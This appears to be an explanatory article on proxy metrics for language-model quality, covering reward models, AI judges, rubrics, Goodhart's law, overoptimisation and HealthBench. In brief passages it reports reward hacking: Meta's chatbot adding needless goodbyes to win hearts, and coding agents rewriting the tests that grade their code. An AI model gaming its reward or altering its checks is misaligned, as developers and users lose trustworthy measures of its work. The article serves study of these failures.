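# Proxy Metrics of Output Quality for Deployed Language Models: Building Them, Optimising Against Them and Finding Their Limits

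## What a quality metric stands in for

A proxy metric is a number that a language model's developer can compute for each reply and use in place of the quality the developer wants. Developers use proxy metrics to train models, choose among a model's replies and decide which version to release. They do so because nobody can compute quality directly, and because the metric tends to correlate with quality, at least at first.

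Meta, for example, wanted its chatbot's replies to satisfy users. A chat log does not record satisfaction, but Meta can count the hearts users leave on replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the chatbot to get more of them. Users leave a heart on only about one reply in a thousand, so Meta first trained a second model to predict the chance of a heart, then trained the chatbot to raise that prediction. The chatbot received more hearts, but it also began saying goodbye to users who were not leaving.

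### Target quality, proxy metric and gold score

Target quality is what the developer wants from an output but cannot measure directly at scale. For Meta, the target was user satisfaction, and the proxy metric was the predicted chance that a user would leave a heart. A gold score is a measure that the developer trusts more than the proxy, keeps out of training and uses to check the proxy. Meta used the hearts that users left during live tests as its gold score. These hearts were still a substitute for satisfaction, as Han and colleagues acknowledge, so a score is "gold" only relative to the proxy it checks.

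Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the mismatch a symbol. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, let $r^*(x,y)$ be the target quality and $\tilde r(x,y)$ the proxy metric. The proxy gap is

$$\Delta(x,y) = r^*(x,y) - \tilde r(x,y).$$

A proxy metric can do harm when it ranks a worse reply above a better one, because training can then raise the score by moving the model from the better reply to the worse one. An error that leaves the ranking intact need not do harm. For example, a metric that scored every reply ten points too high would still rank replies correctly.

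Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reproduced this problem in a controlled, synthetic setup. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model, a network that gives each response a score, in place of human labellers. This gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first but later fell while the proxy score kept climbing, which is called overoptimisation. Gaming, or reward hacking, is the wider term for raising a proxy metric by means that do not raise target quality.

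Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment leaves out a further gap, since labels can differ from what people mean. They cite a robotic hand, trained on human approval, that learned to look as though it were grasping a ball.

Overoptimisation is easily confused with overfitting, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes them. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and scores badly on new ones by the same measure. An overoptimised model scores better even on new prompts, but the measure never fully captured quality. Testing on held-out prompts therefore catches overfitting but can miss overoptimisation completely.

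### Where the score enters

A developer makes a chatbot in stages and can use a quality score at each one. In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Much web text is junk, so developers commonly score pages with a classifier that takes little compute and keep those that score well. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer therefore trains it to reproduce good answers to example prompts, and can again use a score to choose which examples to keep.

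In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying answers, a scorer gives each response a number, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A developer can also leave the parameters unchanged, draw several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of draws. Some developers use it while serving users, and others train the model on the selected responses, as Meta did with four draws per prompt.

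Before a release, the developer can run the candidate model on a fixed set of prompts and compare its average score with that of the model in service. Han and colleagues favour using this comparison to decide whether to release the model, provided the developer also checks helpfulness, factuality, instruction following and safety separately. After the release, the developer monitors and updates the model by collecting new scores from users' reactions, comparing versions in A/B tests on random groups of users, and training the next version on the logs.

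The same metric comes under very different amounts of optimisation pressure at these points. A release gate might choose among ten candidates, while Meta's training runs took on the order of 10,000 steps, each of which moved the chatbot a little further towards responses its scorers rated highly. So a metric can be accurate enough to rank ten ordinary models and still fail as a training target.

### Policy, reward and KL divergence

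To say how hard a developer has pushed, researchers describe the language model as a policy, written $\pi$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The base policy $\pi_0$ is the model before optimisation. The reward is the number that training tries to raise, here a proxy metric or a weighted mix of several. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its base:

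$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. In practice researchers average the quantity over many prompts.

Suppose a user says thank you and the model has only two possible responses, a plain "You're welcome" and an effusive one that ends in "bye". The base policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After training, the effusive response has probability 0.9. The divergence is

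$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

Making a rare response common produces a much larger divergence. If the base policy gave the effusive response a probability of 0.01 and training raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be about 1.61 nats. The divergence doesn't depend on which response is better. Raising the probability of either the effusive or the plain response from 0.5 to 0.9 would give the same 0.368 nats.

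Developers often train the policy to maximise the expected reward minus $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the constant $\beta$ sets how heavily drift is penalised. If the effusive response has a reward of 1, the plain one has a reward of 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the base policy scores 0.5. A policy that writes the effusive response 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.184, or about 0.72, and one that writes it 99% of the time scores only about 0.67. The penalty therefore keeps the policy from writing the effusive response every time. If users would in fact have preferred the plain one, the penalty limits the damage, but the trained policy still writes the effusive response more often than the base policy did.

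### Goodhart's law

The general principle behind these failures comes from monetary policy. Britain's monetary authorities changed their system in 1971, and the economist Charles Goodhart examined the poor results in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a 1975 conference paper reprinted as Goodhart (1984). Central banks had targeted the measure of the money stock with the steadiest past relation to incomes, and hence to inflation. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an online copy of what appears to be Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, says that many of these relations had broken down by 1975, and that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. The entry calls the law a humorous, throwaway line.

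Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, give Goodhart's law in its original form: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The popular version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Goodhart's version is more useful here than the popular one. He claimed only that a correlation observed before anyone optimised against it tends to fail once someone does. Gao and colleagues' gold-score curve rises in its first half, which contradicts the popular version's suggestion that a metric becomes worthless as soon as a developer trains on it.

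Neither form explains why the correlation fails. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart is the effect of noise in the metric. Suppose a metric equals true quality plus random error, perhaps because tired annotators marked some responses carelessly. A developer who draws a hundred responses and keeps the top scorer selects partly for quality and partly for lucky error. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, a response that scores two points above average is on average only one point better. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is fairly benign in this simple model, since a higher score still means higher expected quality and the developer can discount for the noise. However, El-Mhamdi and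 Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long-tailed errors make the strong form more likely.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes outputs outside the range in which the metric worked. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model may score length highly without limit, and the policy will drift towards answers longer than any in that data. They had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. They attribute the fall in their gold scores mainly to this mechanism, since simple noise could not have caused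 a fall. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, says that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the developer optimises something that accompanies quality without producing it. Suppose informative answers earn high marks and also tend to be long. A reward model may then treat length as a sign of quality, and the policy can raise its score by padding. Unlike in the extremal case, where longer answers really were better up to a point, even the first padded sentence adds nothing. The goodbyes in Meta's chatbot look like a causal failure, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, but saying "bye" does not make a conversation pleasant.

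Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own aims. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, people who face a public scoring formula alter their own data at a cost. When that cost grows with the square of the alteration, people shift each input in proportion to its weight in the formula, and the resulting prediction error grows with the square of the weight. Manipulation therefore does the most damage to the features the score relies on most. With a language model, the second agent can be a user who leaves misleading feedback, or the policy itself. In 2022 Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to manipulate a metric actively, but by 2026 Wang and colleagues had listed coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to grade their code.

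### From word overlap to users' reactions

BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, introduced in 2004 for machine-written summaries, were meant to spare researchers the expense of human marking. Both count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a reference text written by a person. A wrong output can therefore score higher than a correct one. If the reference is "The flight leaves at five", the incorrect "The flight leaves at nine" shares four of its five words, while the correct "Your plane departs at 5 pm" shares only "at".

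*Towards Neural Language Evaluators* (2019) collects studies in which BLEU tracked human judgement poorly and, for text simplification, sometimes moved in the opposite direction. *NUBIA* (2020), which proposes a neural replacement, reports that BLEU agreed with human judgement better on bad texts than on good ones, so it became less useful as models improved. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) recounts that models trained on overlap scores such as BLEU produced ungrammatical strings of relevant words.

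Learned metrics such as BLEURT (2020) replaced the counting with a neural network that compares meanings, and Gehrmann says metrics of this type greatly reduced gaming. They still need a reference to compare the output with, but a request for advice or a poem has no single right answer. Reward models need no reference because they learn from people's choices between two responses. Researchers developed them for games and robotics in 2017 and had applied them to summarisation by 2020.

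Human choices are slow and expensive to collect, so developers began prompting language models to grade or compare responses. These models, called judges, need no new training data for each task, but a model trained on a judge's grades inherits its blind spots. A single overall preference doesn't show which aspect of a response was good, so developers also give judges rubrics, which are lists of written criteria to check one by one. For mathematics and code, developers can often run a checker or a set of tests instead of using a learned scorer, but this only checks whether the final answer passes, not the reasoning behind it.

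Older dedicated metrics sometimes judge quality better than newer language models do. Gehrmann tested a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters on hard comparisons between translations. The metric picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, against 80% for OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o from Chinese into English (59% against 77%). On whether a summary is faithful to its article, a dedicated metric beat every language-model judge he tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those two judges agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time, which suggests that the two models respond to the same features of a text, whether or not those are the right ones. Gehrmann thinks some mistakes are repeated because researchers who build reward models and researchers who build metrics rarely read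 one another's work. Fewer than a tenth of all citations are between the two fields.

A metric built on user signals such as hearts, clicks and return visits records the opinions of users rather than annotators. Annotators follow guidelines that a developer wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that those guidelines may not reflect what everyday users care about. User reactions are also plentiful and cost little to collect. But users react without guidelines and seldom leave a heart on a refusal, so Meta's heart predictor sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

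## Building a metric from comparisons, judges and written criteria

Developers score open-ended answers mainly with reward models, judges and rubrics, and they often combine these tools. For example, they can train a reward model on a judge's choices, or have a judge apply a rubric written by experts.

### Collecting comparisons

Labellers usually compare responses instead of grading each one alone, because some labellers grade more strictly than others. One labeller's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, even when both prefer the same response. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had both people and language models choose between responses, because they could not hold all these labellers to one grading standard.

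OpenAI used comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the process in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank four to nine responses to each prompt. This saves time because a single ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned different priorities from the ones OpenAI used to judge the finished model.

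NVIDIA ran a larger and more recent project, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). More than 6,400 annotators compared about 40,000 pairs of responses, with three to five annotators per pair. Judging science answers required a relevant degree, and judging code required experience as a software engineer. Under the guidelines, annotators rated each response for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, verbosity and overall helpfulness, then chose one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and gave a short reason. They could use a search engine but not a chatbot.

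The guidelines also required annotators to skip some prompts, including requests for medical, legal or financial advice. A reward model trained only on this data has no examples of advice where a mistake could harm the user most.

Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But they calculated it after keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely, so it measures agreement in the cleaned data rather than across all the original labels. The choice of vendor may also affect the labels. Annotators from Scale AI tended to call one response "better", while those from Translated gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suspect differences in training, although Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

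Clearer instructions can raise agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, told annotators to look for omissions as well as errors and to concentrate on major ones. Unanimous verdicts on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. This shows that the annotators applied a more uniform rule, but not that the rule was closer to what users want. Concentrating on major errors also means missing more small ones.

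Some developers now show labellers a model's ranking of the responses before they give their own. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes ByteDance doing this with its latest reward models, and credits the practice with making evaluations more consistent and objective. The consistency may come partly from labellers deferring to the model. If so, the new labels will repeat some of the reward model's mistakes.

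### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of probabilities for the next token. To train it on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects two scores to a choice. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) define it in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ is

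$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score. If one response scores 1 point more than the other, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the pairwise logistic loss is

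$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the response the labeller preferred scores 1 higher than the other, the loss is $-\ln 0.731 = 0.313$. If it scores 1 lower, the loss is $-\ln 0.269 = 1.313$.

| Score gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 1.313 |
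| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 2.127 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 3.049 |

If labellers always agreed, the reward model could keep lowering its loss by widening the gap between the two responses' scores. When labellers disagree, widening the gap beyond a certain point raises the loss. For example, if 73% of labellers prefer one response, the average loss is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.58 at a gap of 1 and 0.67 at a gap of 2, so training settles near 1. This assumes each label is a random draw from the whole population of labellers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) identifies this assumption as the usual, often unstated basis for reward models.

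A score gap therefore measures how many labellers prefer a response, not how much better it is. Suppose 90% of labellers notice a spelling mistake, a third notice a false claim, and anyone who notices nothing picks at random. The correctly spelled response wins 95% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.9. The truthful response wins only 67%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.7. The reward model would penalise the spelling mistake about four times as heavily as the false claim.

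The score also has no fixed zero point. Adding 100 to the scores of both responses leaves the gap, the prediction and the loss unchanged, so a score of 2.3 doesn't show whether a response is good. Labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, so the training data doesn't make scores comparable across prompts either. A 2 on a cooking question need not be better than a 1 on a legal one. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting all their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged 0, but a single shift can't make different prompts comparable. The gap between two responses to the same prompt is meaningful, since each extra point multiplies the odds of preference by about 2.7.

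Raheja and Pochhi describe two ways in which real preferences violate the model's assumptions. People can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no set of scores can reproduce. Labellers can also want different things. If 60% prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones, the reward model gives short answers a modest lead of 0.4, and a policy that maximises the score writes short answers for everyone. The two groups can't be identified from pairwise choices, because 100 labellers who each choose short answers 60% of the time would produce the same data.

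Even a good reward model gets many individual comparisons wrong. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by labellers they had trained on and 70% of those made by the group left out. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the models had little room to do better.

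OpenAI collected comparisons on 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, whereas Liu and colleagues used 26 million pairs, far more than people could have labelled. People first checked a smaller "gold" set, with the help of search engines and code execution. The researchers trained a reward model, found the gold pairs it got wrong and searched a large pool for similar pairs. Language models then labelled those, guided by the most similar human-labelled examples, to create a "silver" training set. After eight rounds, the researchers used the resulting reward models to filter and label tens of millions of further pairs without human help. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 79% across seven benchmarks, against 70% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o acting as a judge. The training still used the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so the gain came from careful data.

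### Prompting a judge

In single grading, the judge marks each response on its own. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini mark responses from 1 to 10, rescaled the marks to between 0 and 1, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to get higher marks. Single grading needs only one verdict per response, but the marks are coarse. With 16 responses per prompt and only ten possible marks, some responses had to tie, and the training algorithm can't learn which of two tied responses is better.

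In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses and picks one. This can separate responses that would earn the same mark, but comparing all 16 responses with one another would take 120 verdicts, instead of the 16 needed to mark each one separately. The verdict is also relative, so a bad response can win against a worse one. When Liu and colleagues used judges to label pairs, they randomised the order of the two responses because a judge may favour one position. They also pooled repeated verdicts from several models.

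A developer can also give the judge a reference answer from an expert or a stronger model. The judge then checks whether a response matches a good answer, which can be easier than working out the answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained one model on marks given without a reference and another on marks given with one, then tested both on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring rubrics. The first model scored 24% and the second 32%. However, somebody must supply a reference for every prompt, and a good response that takes a different approach may lose marks.

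Finally, the judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. This uses more computation, and the results from 2025 don't show a consistent benefit. In a table Liu and colleagues compiled, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 83.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether scorers prefer correct content over attractive style. Their own 8-billion-parameter reward model, which writes no reasoning, scored 82.6%. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, the reward model scored 73% and a 70-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 60%. In Gehrmann's test on the faithfulness of summaries, GPT-5 was right 70% of the time with reasoning, while the older GPT-4o was right 73% of the time without it. Newer judges may make better use of reasoning, but a developer should measure the benefit on the task at hand before adopting it.

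As in that test, judges that compare responses can agree with one another more than people do. *TaP* (2025) reports that, on 300 pairs, people agreed with one another almost 80% of the time and language models more than 90%. But agreement between models and people was mostly close to 80%, so the models' higher agreement with one another didn't generally bring them closer to human choices.

### Writing a rubric

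A rubric defines quality for a judge that would otherwise have to use its own definition. Some developers apply one fixed list of principles to every prompt, while others write separate criteria for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a generic list, with items such as "response is concise", produced a worse model than training with prompt-specific criteria, because the generic items didn't cover what each question required.

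Experts can write the criteria, but language models often do it because they are cheaper. Gunjal and colleagues gave a language model a reference answer for each prompt and had it write 7 to 20 criteria. Models trained on these criteria scored 35.9% on HealthBench, about the same as the 34.8% for models trained on criteria written by people. When the language model wrote the criteria without a reference answer, the score fell to 32.0%. The reference answer therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a person or a model wrote the criteria.

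Other teams have changed how they write criteria. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several models propose criteria and a further step merges them. Code then checks the items that have a definite answer, such as a time or a multiple-choice letter, and a judge marks the rest. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes distilling a fixed batch of expert grading into a rubric. The developers use that rubric for training only if it ranks held-out examples as the experts did. This check is sensible because a list of reasonable criteria can still rank outputs badly.

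The weights are often rough guesses. Gunjal and colleagues had a model label each criterion, then set the weights by hand: 1.0 for "essential", 0.7 for "important", 0.3 for "optional" and 0.9 for avoiding a "pitfall". Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark worked better, and they describe fixed weighted sums as potentially brittle. However, a weighted sum shows the developer exactly where a response lost points, while an overall mark leaves the weighting to the judge.

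Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a common formula for the sum. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for a fault. The judge sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion holds for the response and to 0 if it does not. The score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

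A response's score is the total weight of the good criteria it meets and the faults it avoids, divided by the total weight available.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the rubric has four criteria:

- tells the user to blot the stain and not rub it (5)
- mentions professional cleaning (3)
- recommends cold water (2)
- recommends bleach (−4)

A response that advises blotting with cold water and doesn't mention bleach earns 5 + 2 + 4 = 11 of the 14 points, or 0.79. If the model adds "You could also call a professional cleaner", the score rises to 14/14, or 1.0. The score rises by the same amount for someone with an old stain on an expensive carpet, who might find that sentence helpful, as for someone whose wine is still soaking in, who has little use for it.

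Adding up points also lets good advice offset bad advice. A response that meets all three positive criteria but recommends bleach, which could ruin the carpet, scores 10/14, or 0.71. A response that only tells the user to blot the stain scores lower, at 9/14, or 0.64.

Changing the formula can fix this. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports that HealthBench subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points alone. A fault then weighs relatively more, but not enough to change the order here. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which concerns questions about images, describes a veto in which a confirmed fault cancels all other credit.

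| Response | Share of all weight | HealthBench's rule | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blotting and cold water | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same, plus professional cleaning | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All three, plus bleach | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Blotting only | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A veto suits faults that make a response unacceptable. It is too harsh for small faults, and it makes a judge's mistakes more harmful, because one false alarm erases the whole score.

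Judges' error rates vary greatly. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading models on medical rubrics. The open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini on 83%. A smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, agreed on only 62%, and nearly all its errors were cases where it gave credit and the majority did not. Training against such a lenient judge would reward many responses for criteria they had not met.

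### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the largest rubric sets written by experts. According to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 conversations, with 48,562 criteria in all and a median of 11 per conversation. Language models generated most of the conversations, so the questions may differ from those that patients ask.

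Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Does the Citation Matter?*. A response earns 7 points if it "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections", and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but physicians also agreed on 34 general "consensus" criteria that apply to many.

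A rubric can give an omission extra weight by counting it twice, once as points not earned and once as points deducted. In one conversation that Ravichandran and colleagues reproduce, a clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who is still bleeding and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help at once and deducts 10 for failing to direct them to emergency care. It also gives 7 points for mentioning fluids and 8 for stating a dose of clotting factor. The response mentioned fluids but did not tell the clinician to call for help or state a dose, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to 0, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows a single conversation to score below 0, so averages from the two are not strictly comparable.

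OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the criteria, and OpenAI checked its marks against physicians'. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the 60,896 physician judgements that OpenAI collected for this check. Physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them that often. OpenAI therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to accuracy on "met" and "not met". On this measure, the judge that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the comparison on 3,000 examples and again got 0.71, against 0.68 when they compared physicians with one another. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer open model, Gemma-4-31B, which scored 0.70 against physicians' 0.67.

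A judge can match a physician's marks about as well as another physician can, but physicians don't match one another very closely. At least one physician dissented on 22.5% of the cases that Borgohain and Mariathas examined, even though most cases had only two or three graders. Differences in how strictly individual physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks, so replacing a few graders would barely reduce disagreement. The odds of disagreement were 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medical evidence itself was uncertain. Developers may get more consistent marks by writing clearer scenarios, although these problems explained only about 3% of the total variation.

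The physicians' judgements also cover only the 34 consensus criteria, not the tens of thousands that apply to single conversations. Good agreement on the consensus criteria doesn't guarantee good agreement on the others. According to *MeditronFO*, Gemma-4-31B was stricter than GPT-4.1 on the consensus criteria but more lenient on the conversation-specific ones. No single correction could reconcile the two judges' scores, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has marked them.

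### Choosing between them

Human comparisons cost the most per label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rule of thumb of $2 to $5 per human comparison and about a tenth of that for a model judge, though it gives no measurements. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost $200,000 to $500,000 from people and $20,000 to $50,000 from a judge. A reward model is cheap to run once trained, while a judge costs money for every verdict. Rubrics can multiply that cost, because marking 16 responses on 11 criteria takes 176 verdicts if the judge considers each criterion separately.

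Expert rubrics also take a long time to write. Zheng and colleagues built ClinConsensus, a set of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria each. Physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and its rubric, and others spent 2 to 4 hours checking it. The set cost about 1.6 million yuan, or roughly 640 yuan per case. That is affordable for a fixed test, but a chatbot receives new questions all the time, and experts can't write a rubric for each one. One compromise is to reuse criteria. *Health-SCORE* (2026) grouped similar HealthBench criteria and, with expert review, condensed them into 29 general ones.

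| | Reward model from comparisons | Judge without a rubric | Judge with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Collecting labels | Every verdict | Writing criteria, then every verdict |
| Coverage | Any prompt, but less reliable on kinds absent from the training data | Any prompt the judge can understand | Only prompts that have criteria |
| Legibility | One number with no explanation | A mark, with reasons if requested | Points for each criterion |
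| What it leaves out | Faults that labellers miss, and minority preferences | Faults that the judge misses | Anything without a criterion |

A rubric's main advantage is that the developer can find the criterion a response failed, read it and correct it if it is wrong. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, point out that this advantage depends on the rubric's format. Yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, written critiques are more informative but hard to turn into a number, and criteria with several described levels fall in between.

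A score that is easy to interpret can still be incomplete. The carpet rubric has no criterion for length, so a 2,000-word answer could score 1.0. A labeller comparing it with a three-sentence answer might well choose the shorter one without needing a rule about length.

A rubric can also include more than a good answer needs. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from leading hospitals to answer 285 of their cases, and other physicians marked the answers. On average, the answers met only 10 of the 30 criteria. Some of the missing items may have been real omissions, but busy physicians may also have left out things the patient didn't need to hear. A model trained to meet all 30 will learn to write much fuller answers than these physicians did, and the rubric doesn't measure whether patients would be better off.

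## Testing a metric before optimising against it

The surest way to test a metric is to train a language model on it and see whether the answers improve. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), call this the gold standard but consider it too expensive for routine use. Developers can run cheaper checks first.

| Check | Pass | Failure |
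|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out human labels | The metric agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another | It agrees much less often, or most of its errors go in one direction |
| Accuracy on a reward-model benchmark | It prefers the better response across varied alternatives and in every category | It does well on average but badly in one category |
| Ranking of whole models | It puts models in the same order as people do | It favours one model or family |
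| Length, format and position | The score stays about the same when only these change | Padding, headings or a change of order alters the verdict |
| Empty or meaningless responses | Nearly all get the lowest score | Some get credit |
| A small amount of optimisation | The gold score rises with the proxy | The gold score stalls or falls |

Counting the verdicts is worth doing before any of these tests. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which a judge appeared to mark 190 trivia answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, although the researchers had already seen wrong answers in the transcripts. Their code searched each verdict for "CORRECT", which also appears in "INCORRECT", so it counted incorrect verdicts as correct.

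### Agreement with people

The developer first compares the metric with human labels that played no part in building it. The metric's rate of agreement with those labels means little unless the developer also knows how often people agree with one another. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, wrongly predicted over a quarter of its labellers' choices, but the labellers disagreed with one another almost as often.

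*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites an analysis of language-processing papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as a judge validated it against people. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also tested ten recent models as judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with several prompts and rating scales.

In one task, the judges rated how toxic or how positive sentences were, and 10 to 15 people rated each sentence too. On a scale of 1 to 7, the judges' averages differed from people's by only 0.11 points. But overratings and underratings cancel out in an average, and most of the toxicity judges were off by more than half a point on individual sentences. The scale also affected the ratings. Judges asked for a number from −3 to 3 overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because 0 suggests "neutral" rather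 than the middle of the range.

In the other task, judges marked answers to hard questions right or wrong by comparing them with a reference answer. They were correct 96.5% of the time. This figure may be slightly too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the judges' own verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the setups agreed, so an error that nearly all the judges shared would count as correct.

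Judges with similar accuracy also made different kinds of error. Switching models changed the share of errors in which the judge accepted a wrong answer by up to 56 percentage points, and a detailed prompt lowered it by 29 points. A developer who plans to train on the verdicts should check this share separately from accuracy, because a false acceptance rewards a wrong answer that the policy may then repeat, while a false rejection mostly wastes a good response.

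### Reward-model benchmarks

A reward-model benchmark pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and a reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better response higher. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between this accuracy and the performance of policies trained on the reward models. Two reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, suspect that some reward models' gains on standard benchmarks come from overfitting, and test the models on transformed versions of the benchmark inputs.

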